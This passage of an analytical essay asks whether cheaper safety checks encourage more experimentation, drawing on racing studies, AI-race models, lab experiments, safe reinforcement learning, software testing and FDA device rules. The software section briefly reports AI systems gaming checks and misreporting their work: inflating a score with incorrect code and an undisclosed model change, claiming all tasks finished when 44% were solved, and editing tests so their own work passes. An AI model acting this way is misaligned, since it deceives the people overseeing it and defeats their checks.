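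Other racing studies found larger offsets, or found that the added risk fell on people other than drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means that drivers offset the full benefit. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. So even when drivers offset only part of their own safety gain, bystanders can end up worse off, because the new equipment doesn't protect them.

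### How far firms resemble drivers

Trammell suggests that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because driving slightly faster can win a race, whereas speeding saves an ordinary driver a few minutes. Firms that compete to be first are more like racing drivers in this respect, and firms that sell a mature product are more like ordinary drivers.

Drivers' behavior is a poor guide to how firms treat experiments that could end in catastrophe. Drivers risk their own bodies, so they bear much of the harm from a crash, while a firm may bear little of the harm from a disaster. Drivers also see minor accidents often enough to notice that cars have become safer or that they themselves are taking too much risk. A firm whose errors are rare and final doesn't get this feedback. But a firm's extra trial can teach people something useful, which an extra risky overtake rarely does.

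People can also take more risk because someone else will pay for more of the harm, even when that harm is no less likely than before. Economists call this moral hazard and distinguish it from risk compensation. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making car insurance compulsory or limiting liability, and found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. An approval requirement that also shields approved products from lawsuits, as US courts have ruled for some medical devices, can produce both moral hazard and risk compensation.

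Competition doesn't always work against safety. The political scientist Allan Dafoe points out in an online comment that rivals will invest in any kind of safety that helps them win. A racing team, for example, wants brakes that work. The danger is with safety that doesn't improve performance, because the firms that stay in the race have less to spend on it as competitive pressure grows.

### How competition turns safety into performance

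Dafoe also helped develop a model that Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) made available as an interactive tool, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The model starts from a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

In the explanation by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, each company has to give up some safety to gain performance. The discovery makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets a company reach higher performance at its old level of risk. Because the company needs performance to beat its rivals, it trades the added safety for more performance, which can use up the whole safety gain.

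A simpler contest than theirs shows how. Two firms each choose a level of performance. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance $T$, and the chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out the prize is $e^{-T/S}$, where $S$ is again safety work. In equilibrium each firm chooses $S/2$, so $T = S$ and the chance of avoiding disaster is 37%, however large $S$ is. If the firms agreed to halve their performance, each would still have an even chance of winning, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 61%. But either firm could then gain by breaking the agreement.

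As in Trammell's model, a limit on performance changes the result. If neither firm's performance can exceed 3, safety work beyond $S = 6$ is no longer offset, and at $S = 60$ the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%. Modeling Cooperation infers that safety work may help most when companies care so little about safety that they are already at the limit. If companies are holding back somewhat, small safety improvements may only encourage them to push performance higher, and only a large one is certain to reduce the risk. The model leaves out the possibility that safety work helps researchers raise the limit.

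Total risk can rise in the model only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore gives much more support to the worry that the safety benefit will shrink than to the worry that total risk will rise.

In a related model, making a technology safer can also increase the overall chance of disaster, but by a different mechanism. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing for a strategic technology. Each can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker but safer one, or wait until it understands more. In one numerical example, losing the race is 30% as bad as the disaster. If the most powerful version has a risk of disaster above about 20% per attempt,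 neither state uses it while the technology is still dangerous. If the risk is below about 17%, both always use it. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% therefore increases the overall chance of disaster, which falls again only with further improvement.

The increase comes from a jump between strategies, so it occurs only when a small gain in safety crosses such a threshold. Greater hostility raises the thresholds. States desperate to win use the most powerful version at higher levels of danger, and making it safer then reduces the risk. The example also assumes that the two states settle on the least dangerous of the stable strategies.

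### The number of competitors

How hard each firm races depends on how many rivals it has. In the simple contest, the chance that $n$ identical firms avoid disaster is $e^{-(n-1)}$, which is 37% for two firms, 14% for three and 5% for four. In a fuller model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which UChicago News describes in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm also spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing even when the prize has a negative expected value, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Some people behave similarly in the laboratory, where participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose the unsafe option even at the highest private risk.

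This result complicates the claim, because a shared check that lets more firms enter a race could increase experimentation but lower the care that each firm takes. Much depends on whether the firms are competing for a single prize. Twenty boiler makers selling to different customers have less reason to cut corners than twenty firms competing in a race where only the first will earn anything.

The pressure on each competitor also depends on costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyse two developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Whether cheaper computing makes them safer depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance rises. If both developers double their spending on safety and on performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

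$$2^{\alpha-\theta\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well computing power produces safety and performance, and $\theta$ measures how much performance gets in the way of safety. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1. With $\theta = 0$, they rise to about 12.7 to 1. Cheaper computing lowers safety whenever $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values and did not prove them in general.

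The effect of subsidizing only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that it can be very safe without losing its lead, but a small one can make matters worse, because the other developer may take less care in order to catch up. So a testing service that only one firm can afford may lead that firm's rivals to take less care.

Faster safety work doesn't necessarily end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while the threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed rate. If the firms are level and only slightly above the threshold, they can both pause until safety catches up, but they race if they are far above it. In the version where danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race even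 when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests rewarding developers for what they do with their resources, for example with a discount for those who pass a safety audit. Safety would then help a firm compete, so the firm would have a reason to keep some of the safety it gained, but also a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

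## What controlled experiments show

No controlled experiment appears to test the whole claim. Such an experiment would make a bad error permanent, give some participants a check of known quality and others none, and count each group's trials. Existing experiments vary only one part of this. Some remove the threat of a lasting loss and record whether people explore more, which tests whether fear deters trials. Others block the dangerous actions of a machine that learns by trial and error, and record how well it learns. None involves a real catastrophe or a real technology market, so the results can show the direction of an effect, but its size could be very different for a firm that faces ruin.

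### A lemonade stand under threat of closure

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) asked people at a Harvard laboratory to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. Each period, participants chose a location, price, colour and amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried selling elsewhere. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe. Participants could therefore refine what already worked or accept some poor results while they looked for something better.

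Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 participants to five payment schemes:

| Payment | What early failure cost | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | Some pay | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | Nothing | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of closure | The whole second half | 47% | 45% |
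| The same, with a threat of closure and compensation | The second half, less $2.50 | 59% | 65% |

The threat was that the game would end after ten periods for anyone whose total profits by then were below 800 francs, the laboratory's currency. Removing the threat raised the share of choices outside the business district from 47% to 82%. Recipes also varied about 50% more, so participants experimented more boldly as well as more often. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said the threat had forced them to concentrate on the business district.

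Compensation restored about a third of the exploration that the threat had suppressed. It was insurance rather than verification, and it covered only part of the loss. Someone earning 111 francs a period would have made 555 francs in the second half, but the compensation was 250. Its effect on success is less certain than it appears in the table, because the last column leaves out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, the threat still reduced success, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant.

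The experiment is good evidence that fear of a loss can deter trials, but not that permanence itself matters. People who received half of all profits explored about as little as people who faced closure, even though they could recover from a bad period. The fixed-wage group shows that removing the penalty for failure is not enough. Exploring did not affect its members' pay, even if they found the school, and only 55% kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those who could fail early without penalty and profit later. A check that removes the danger from a project will do little to encourage a firm that gains nothing if the project succeeds.

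The direction of the effect also depends on how high the threshold is. Participants could earn 800 francs by following the old manager's advice, so avoiding new locations was the safe choice. Ederer and Manso acknowledge that their prediction depends on this. If only a new location could have earned enough to meet the threshold, the same threat might have encouraged exploration, much as a firm with a failing product may gamble on a new one.

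Huang and two colleagues registered a repeat of the experiment in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (2025). They planned to test all five schemes on at least 379 people in China and three of them, without the threat of closure, on at least 144 people in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed the study as under way. The experiment would test the claim more directly if it added a sixth scheme, in which people under threat of closure could pay for an imperfect test of a location before selling there.

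### Searching when a bad result ends the round

Removing a threat had a less clear effect in an online search task. In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) had 62 people look for high scores on a grid of 121 squares, where neighbouring squares had similar scores. Each person played five rounds in which any score below 50 ended the round, and five in which a low score only added less to the total.

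Without the threat that a bad choice would end the round, people explored more of the grid and cared less whether a square was likely to score above 50. But the average distance between consecutive choices was about the same either way. People also scored lower without the threat, apparently because their wider search took them to many poor squares. Part of the difference in scores may come from the rules, since people could keep making bad choices in a safe round but only one in a risky round.

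The effect may have been larger in the lemonade stand because early failure there carried no penalty once the threat was gone, while a poor square on the grid still reduced the participant's bonus.

Schulz and colleagues also compared people with an algorithm for searching safely. The algorithm estimates a range of likely scores for every option and treats an option as safe if even the low end of its range is above the threshold. Among the safe options, it looks for those that might have the highest score and those that, even if they score poorly, might reveal that further options are safe. People often chose options that might score highest but showed little or no interest in those that would only have widened the safe area. Individuals under threat seem to neglect learning which other options are safe, and a shared testing laboratory could supply that knowledge.

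In a separate experiment, 61 people in six groups searched along a line of 21 options. The researchers set the threshold so that between 55% and 80% of the options would end the round, depending on the group. The level of danger made no detectable difference to people's scores or to how far they moved between choices. Schulz and colleagues suggest that any threshold may make people equally cautious. If so, a check that reduced a danger without removing it might lead to few extra trials. But with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

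### Racing a rival

Participants in the preceding experiments had no competitors, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, people played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average.

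The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group.

The paper's formulas give the average earnings, in points, of players who never change their choice:

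| Maximum risk | Actual share of Unsafe choices | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 0.9, two players who always chose Unsafe would each earn 6.8 points on average, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Someone who chose Unsafe and won had a 51% chance of losing everything. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 0.9 than at 0.6, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect the choice, but the data supported neither prediction.

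According to the paper's averages, participants chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 0.1 than when it was 0.9, although one of its figure captions gives the opposite direction. This difference in risk is similar to the effect of a check that caught 89% of setbacks, which would lower the maximum risk from 0.9 to 0.1. On these averages, the share of Unsafe choices would rise by about 8 percentage points with such a check, while a typical winner's chance of a setback would fall from 51% to 6.4%, compared with 5.6% if nobody changed their behaviour. Risk compensation would therefore offset only a little of the check's benefit, whereas it can offset all of it in the safety-performance tradeoff model.

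But this comparison is weak. The researchers added the group with the lowest risk after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 80% higher, which would turn an even chance into roughly 65%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind in one version of the analysis, but the relationship was not statistically significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, it disappeared or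 reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect.

The most important result for actors who don't wait for a check is that more than half of the choices in this race were Unsafe. The claim depends on people holding back out of fear, and those choices showed no such restraint. If firms copy their rivals, as the players seem to have done, one firm that skips a slow voluntary check may lead others to skip it too.

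A gate that applied to everyone might prevent this. With a maximum risk of 0.6 or 0.9, a player facing a rival who always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe does best by making the same choice. Both players would therefore gain from a rule that held them to Safe. This is an inference from the payoffs, because the experiment didn't include such a rule or any check to wait for. The Unsafe choices also weren't experiments in the full sense, because they moved a player forward without teaching anyone anything about the technology.

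### Machines that learn behind a filter

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It has to explore, and some of what it tries may wreck the machine it controls. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning this way without ever making a fatal mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concluded that a program that explores enough to be sure of eventually behaving optimally in any environment will sooner or later be destroyed or disabled in a dangerous one, which it called "a fundamental negative result" for the field. The paper lists safer ways to explore, including copying an expert, asking for help, practising in a simulator and keeping exploration within bounds.

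A *safety filter* sets such bounds. It checks each action before the machine carries it out, and replaces any that would lead to a state from which avoiding failure is no longer guaranteed. The filter has to intervene well before the failure. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 40 metres to stop. A filter that first brakes 30 metres from a wall acts too late, while one that always brakes at 80 metres prevents the crash but also blocks a lot of harmless driving.

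*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce final performance. A perfect filter replaces every action that would take the program out of the safe states, and no others. The program then never fails during training, and any learning method that would normally settle on a best behaviour still does. With the filter in place, that behaviour earns as much reward in the long run as the best behaviour that is always safe.

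This filter has a 100% catch rate, no false alarms and no fee. The theorem also assumes that training starts in a safe state and that neither the environment nor the filter changes. That last assumption is a serious limitation for a fast-changing technology.

Oh and colleagues then tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. The filtered programs had no safety violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as the unfiltered ones. The comparison may understate the value of a filter, because an unfiltered program in a simulator can fail and start again, while a permanent failure would have ended its learning.

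*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter on a program that learned to plan the path of a drifting vehicle. With the filter, the program learned faster and earned a higher average reward than without it. At first, the filter corrected the planned path heavily, but the vehicle still strayed far enough to end many attempts early. Later the program proposed safer paths, the filter intervened less, and the attempts lasted longer. These results suggest that a filter can speed up learning, even though it narrows the range of actions a program tries, because longer attempts give the program more useful experience.

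These experiments test whether a learning program can still find good solutions when a check blocks its worst mistakes. They do not show that a check makes people more willing to experiment, because a program has no fear to overcome and runs as many trials as its programmers schedule.

The results depend on the quality of the safety filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learned filter by removing parts of its training. In one task, a program controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it. When the filter was trained without the part that discouraged unnecessary restrictions, it still kept the cart safe, but the program controlled the cart less well. When the extra examples of failure were left out of the training data, failures increased and control was slightly worse.

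## What software teams do when checking is cheap

A software team, unlike a learning program, decides how often to change its product. Software is also the most favourable case for the claim that easier checking leads to more experiments. A computer can run thousands of tests on every change, a team can usually restore the old version within minutes, and the engineers bear much of the harm from an outage, because they have to fix it at night while their firm loses sales. If the claim fails for software, it is unlikely to hold in fields where checks are slow and errors are permanent.

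Some software doesn't fit this description. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fault in routing software at the telephone company Orange stopped the French emergency numbers from working for seven hours in 2021 and indirectly caused five deaths. The harm fell on callers, and repairing the software could not undo it.

### From a test to a rollback

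Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, describes the checks that a change goes through:

1. *Unit tests* check one small piece of code at a time, usually in milliseconds.
2. *System tests* check the assembled program, which can take hours.
3. In a *canary release*, engineers install the new version on a few servers and watch what happens to real traffic.
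4. If nothing goes wrong, they extend the release in stages. If something does, they restore the old version, which is called a rollback.

When a test catches a bug, the bug harms no users. A canary release exposes some users to bugs and can still miss them, but it can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

The speed at which error reports arrive also helps engineers to identify the kind of fault. Suppose the traffic on the new version grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, every $K$ hours. If engineers have received $C$ reports so far and reports now arrive at a rate of $R$ an hour, the order of the fault is

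$$U = \frac{RK}{C}.$$

With $K = 1$ and 20 reports so far, a rate of 20 an hour gives $U = 1$, which means the code is simply broken and reports grow in line with traffic. A rate of 40 an hour gives $U = 2$, which points to one user's request damaging data that another user's request later reads. Restoring the old version fixes the first fault. For the second, it prevents further damage, but somebody still has to repair the data already damaged.

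### Error budgets

Changes cause most outages, according to Google's *Principles*, so the people responsible for reliability have a reason to resist new releases. Google addresses this with an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure that a team may use up.

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company doesn't aim for perfect reliability. Extreme reliability slows down new features and makes them more expensive, and users hardly notice it because their mobile network fails more often than the service does. Managers therefore choose a target below 100%, and the gap between the target and 100% is the error budget. According to the blog post *Error Budgets*, a team releases new versions while some of the budget remains, and when none is left, it stops releasing and works on reliability.

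In a quarter of 90 days, a target of 99.99% allows about 13 minutes of downtime. Suppose, with invented figures, that one release in 50 contains a fault that would take the whole service down for 10 minutes before a rollback:

| Checks before full release | Average downtime per release | Releases that the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 minutes | 65 |
| Tests that catch three quarters of faults | 0.05 minutes | 260 |
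| The same tests, then a canary release to 5% of users that reveals four fifths of the remaining faults | 0.012 minutes | 1,080 |
| The same checks, with a target of 99.999% | 0.012 minutes | 108 |

The handbook likewise says, without giving figures, that a team with adequate tests can make more changes before reliability falls too low. Google adds that developers release features faster as failures become rarer, and slow down again when new bugs appear.

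An error budget is an agreed form of risk compensation. A team that uses its whole budget has the same 13 minutes of downtime whether it has good tests or none, so it gets the entire benefit of good tests as extra releases. The budget also works like an adaptive speed limit, because it restricts releases more after outages. However, the handbook describes how Google works and what its engineers believe, and does not compare teams that have good tests with similar teams that lack them.

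### Bolder designs at Amazon

Better checks can also lead engineers to try bigger changes. Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used *formal methods*, which means proving properties of a design mathematically or checking it exhaustively. Their main tool was TLA+, a language for describing a design as possible states and the steps between them. The engineer also writes down what must never happen, such as the loss of a stored file. A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the design can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there.

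Newcombe and colleagues write in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that they can quickly verify deep changes or learn, "without doing harm", that the changes are unsafe. An earlier version, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), reports that TLA+ had proved valuable on all ten large systems where engineers had tried it, either by revealing subtle bugs or by giving the engineers enough confidence to make aggressive changes for the sake of speed.

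Brooker (2024), one of the engineers, highlights three bugs from the 2015 paper that appeared only after sequences of up to 35 steps. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such bugs. If two things could happen at each step and only one sequence led to the failure, a random test of 35 steps would find it about once in 34 billion attempts.

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a wider set of methods, including another language for modelling designs, called P, and deliberately injecting faults into running systems. Amazon's engineers still said TLA+ gave them the confidence to make aggressive optimisations. Bernardi and colleagues quote a similar account, in which formal checks allow cautious engineers "to be bolder in their protocol design choices without increasing risk".

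This testimony supports the third step of the claim, that some trials become worth running once a check exists. But it comes from people who chose the method and argue for it, and nobody counted the optimisations that Amazon's engineers would have attempted without it. The method also has gaps. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* says the engineers knew of no feasible way to predict long, severe slowdowns, which arise from the behaviour of the whole system.

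### What the DORA surveys can show

The usual source of evidence from many companies is the surveys run by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google. DORA asks software workers how often their team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release fails and how quickly the team recovers. It has generally found that teams with automated tests release more often, and that teams that release more often have fewer failures per release.

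The claim predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if automated tests had no effect. Suppose that 50 skilled teams release 20 times a month and 50 less skilled teams release twice a month, whether or not they automate their tests. If 40 of the skilled teams and 10 of the others automate, those 50 teams average 16.4 releases a month and the rest average 5.6. Frequent releases could also lead teams to automate, because a team that releases every day can't check everything by hand.

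Researchers can adjust for skill only as well as they can measure it, and here the same people report both their practices and their results. A better test would be to give automatic checks to randomly chosen teams and count every team's releases before and after.

### Experiments connected to live systems

A before-and-after comparison exists for one system at Meta. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers there test changes to the software that recommends content. They replay recorded user requests to a trial version. No user depends on the trial version, but it can call services that are also used to answer live requests. In one case, a trial version sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service, and some of the service's machines could not answer any requests until engineers restarted them.

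Meta introduced three protections. If engineers can copy a shared service, the trial version uses the copy. If they can't, a monitor cancels the experiment when problems in the shared service persist. Engineers can also confine the trial's requests to a small group of machines, so that a crash can't spread to the rest.

Over 90 days, programs in the copied services crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the programs that served real users. Many of these crashes were repeats, so the figure doesn't count distinct faults. In a separate three-month period, the monitors cancelled about 5% of one service's experiments. Four fifths of those cancellations came from a detector that detects trouble in the shared service but can't identify which experiment caused it, so false alarms may have stopped up to about 4% of the experiments.

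The protections don't appear to have led to more experiments. Of the measured experiments, 46% took place before Meta introduced the protections, 8% during their introduction and 46% afterwards. Faults continued afterwards, but Nadgowda and colleagues recorded no further cost from the kinds of failure that the protections targeted. This improvement probably didn't come from running fewer experiments, since the shares before and after were equal. Fear had not stopped engineers from running these experiments before the protections existed.

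Meta also cut experiments on proposed changes by 25% by skipping those that a change could not affect. This lost no useful information as long as the record of dependencies was complete, so a team that runs fewer experiments is not always learning less.

### A score that replaces a signature

Automatic checks can also remove a delay between one trial and the next. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which AI models propose improvements to the ranking of search results, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to keep. They judge each new version by a single score, which measures how well it predicts users' clicks and bookings in seven days of data it has not seen. A researcher sets the goals and settles disagreements between the models, but the score allowed the system to continue without human approval at each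 step.

A version designed by people had raised the score by 0.118 points in about a month. The automated system added 0.083 in about a week, using roughly eleven times as much computing time. Two of its early versions did worse than the version they were meant to improve. Because another trial was easy to run, the system could test whether the design or an unsuitable training setting had caused this. Changing the setting raised the second version's gain over the original system from 0.068 to 0.159. Wu and Hsieh think a team that could not run trials so easily would probably have abandoned the design.

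This is an example of a check allowing more trials, but the comparison is weak. Each result comes from a single run, the month of human work included building tools that the automated system inherited, and no human team had the same extra week and computing power. The check also had a serious gap, because the AI sometimes raised the score with incorrect code, for example by making the model larger without saying so, and a person had to read the code to find this.

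### Proofs that nobody reads

Checking a mathematical proof is harder to game than a score. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed five AI agents that wrote mathematics, software and a chip design. A small program called the Lean kernel checked every step of every proof and rejected any proof with a gap. Hickey read the statements that the agents were proving but never the proofs. In 37 days, the agents made 2,087 commits (recorded sets of changes) to the mathematics project, an average of 56 a day, and 43% of these commits came during periods of at least an hour without human direction.

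Hickey concludes that machine checking is essential to productivity at this speed, since one person could never have read so much. No incorrect proof entered the record, because the kernel is designed to reject them. But the kernel doesn't check whether a correctly proved statement is what the person wanted, and most errors in the project arose in statements and designs. The agents kept a log of design errors that were caught, with entries numbered up to 256.

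The proofs did not cover the whole chip either. In the first design Hickey submitted, 32% of the storage elements came from code generated by a checked program, and the agents wrote the code for the rest. The study involves one expert with decades of experience in formal methods and has no comparison group. Hickey also withdrew an early estimate of the cost of checking after a repeat changed the figure by a factor of 52.

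### Checks that cost more than they catch

A check doesn't help if it misses the same errors as whoever did the work. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) tested Praxa, a system that controls what AI agents may do. An agent attempted 12 computer tasks three times each in a basic version, then again in a version that planned its budget, checked its own work and rolled back failed changes. Each version succeeded in 17 of its 36 attempts. The version with the checks read 37% more tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) and wrote 51% more.

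The agent went through 42 rounds of verification and 13 rollbacks, but its total number of successes didn't change. It solved one task twice that the basic version had never solved, and lost one success on each of two others. Creadore suggests that checking used up effort without adding new information, and that the agent missed its own mistakes because the same model did the work and the checking. The test had few tasks and always ran the basic version first, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. It measured success, so it doesn't show whether people would run more experiments with such a system.

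A test written by someone else can catch errors that self-checking misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted finished work every time, but an outside test showed that it had solved only 44% of its tasks.

Outside tests can be wrong too. Google's engineers describe tests that check an outdated settings file and so report a fault that someone has already fixed in a newer version. Small error rates also add up across many tests. If each of 1,000 tests fails by mistake once in 10,000 runs, about 9.5% of harmless changes will fail at least one test, and if the rate is once in 1,000 runs, 63% will. Engineers then learn to rerun failed tests until they pass, which also lets real errors through.

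### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Many teams require a colleague to read each change before release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that large organisations had too few reviewers even before AI agents began to write code. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that agents can propose more chip designs than people and testing tools can examine, so the number of accepted changes can fall even as proposals increase. Catalini and colleagues expect this shortage of verification across the economy.

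Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week. If AI raises submissions from 40 to 80 a week, the backlog grows by 30 a week. Waiting times rise steeply even before submissions reach 50, as in the earlier queue calculation. If only 44% of submissions are sound, the reviewers approve 22 a week and spend most of their time on faulty ones. An automatic test that first removed every faulty change would leave about 35 sound ones a week, which the team could review with time to spare.

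Checks that take little effort are therefore most valuable when they come before those that take more. If the team asks its reviewers to read faster, they are likely to catch fewer errors. If it uses another AI model to review the work, the two models may share blind spots, as Creadore suspected. Wang adds that a model that can edit the tests may change them until its own work passes. The backlog is a drawback of requiring checks, and a team under pressure to release may drop the requirement.

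### Errors that nobody can roll back

Checking a design before anybody builds it carries over best to other technologies, because it doesn't rely on repairing damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus improved the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12% with CompCert, a formally verified program that translates source code into machine instructions. But a proof covers only a model of the real system. *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* points out that a proof about a computer chip usually assumes perfect digital behaviour and doesn't account for overheating. People still need physical tests to check whether the model is accurate, and for some technologies those tests are the dangerous part.

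Canary releases carry over to other technologies only if a small trial does little harm and any fault appears while people are still monitoring the trial. Error budgets do not carry over, because a team that uses up its 13 minutes of downtime gets another 13 the next quarter, whereas one irreversible catastrophe uses up the budget permanently.

Other fields can copy the way Hickey's project separated reversible trials from irreversible steps. Its agents could try any number of proofs and designs, which could fail without harming anyone, but they had to stop before submitting a chip for manufacture, buying something or messaging an outsider. Hickey approved seven such acts and decided against five others.

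Chip makers have worked this way for decades, because they can change a chip freely in simulation but not after it is manufactured. Even so, in a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of custom chip projects reported that the first manufactured version succeeded. The other teams could correct the design and pay for another version.

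## What happened when approval rules for medical products changed

A failed implant is harder to undo than a faulty software update, and checks on medical products cost millions of dollars and take months. Medical products are therefore better evidence than software about technologies whose errors are hard to reverse and whose checks are slow and expensive.

The longest-running dispute about such checks concerns the US drug amendments of 1962. Federal law had required safety tests since 1938, and the amendments also required makers to show that a new drug works. Peltzman evaluated the amendments in 1973. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) summarises his argument that stricter testing produces valuable information but can also delay new products, make entry more expensive and leave fewer products on the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and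 colleagues replied in 2010 that approval builds demand for new products, which encourages firms to enter.

The 1962 amendments covered all new drugs at once, so any estimate of their effect depends on a guess about how many drugs would have appeared without them. In 2000 Alexander Tabarrok looked for other evidence in off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the regulator has not assessed. In 2021 Casey Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question with evidence from this century. Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because the regulator has changed the rules for some types but not for similar ones.

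### Device classes and the comparison they allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Most makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New Class III devices, which have high or unknown risks, generally need clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. At those averages, a device that would earn $50 million before these costs would be worth submitting in Class II but not in Class III.

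The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) uses these moves as a natural experiment. For example, in 1994 the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, while extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III. Suppose that patents for daily-wear lenses then rose from 8 to 22 a year and those for extended-wear lenses from 8 to 10. The estimated effect of the move would be the difference between the two increases, or 12 patents a year.

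The estimate is sound only if the affected types and the comparison types would have developed in the same way without a move. Their similar trends in the decade before a move support this assumption, and so does the timing, which was hard to predict. The contact lens decision, for example, took ten years, largely because the necessary data were in manufacturers' confidential applications.

Rogers studies 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to II on its own initiative, including spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. The main analysis leaves out moves that firms had requested, because a firm may ask for a lower class when it has a product ready. A much larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to I, mainly in 1996 and 1998. Rogers compares the affected types with three groups: types with similar figures in the five years before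 the move, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later. These are the estimates from the first comparison, which Rogers prefers, per device type and year:

| Outcome | Before III to II | Change | Before II to I | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
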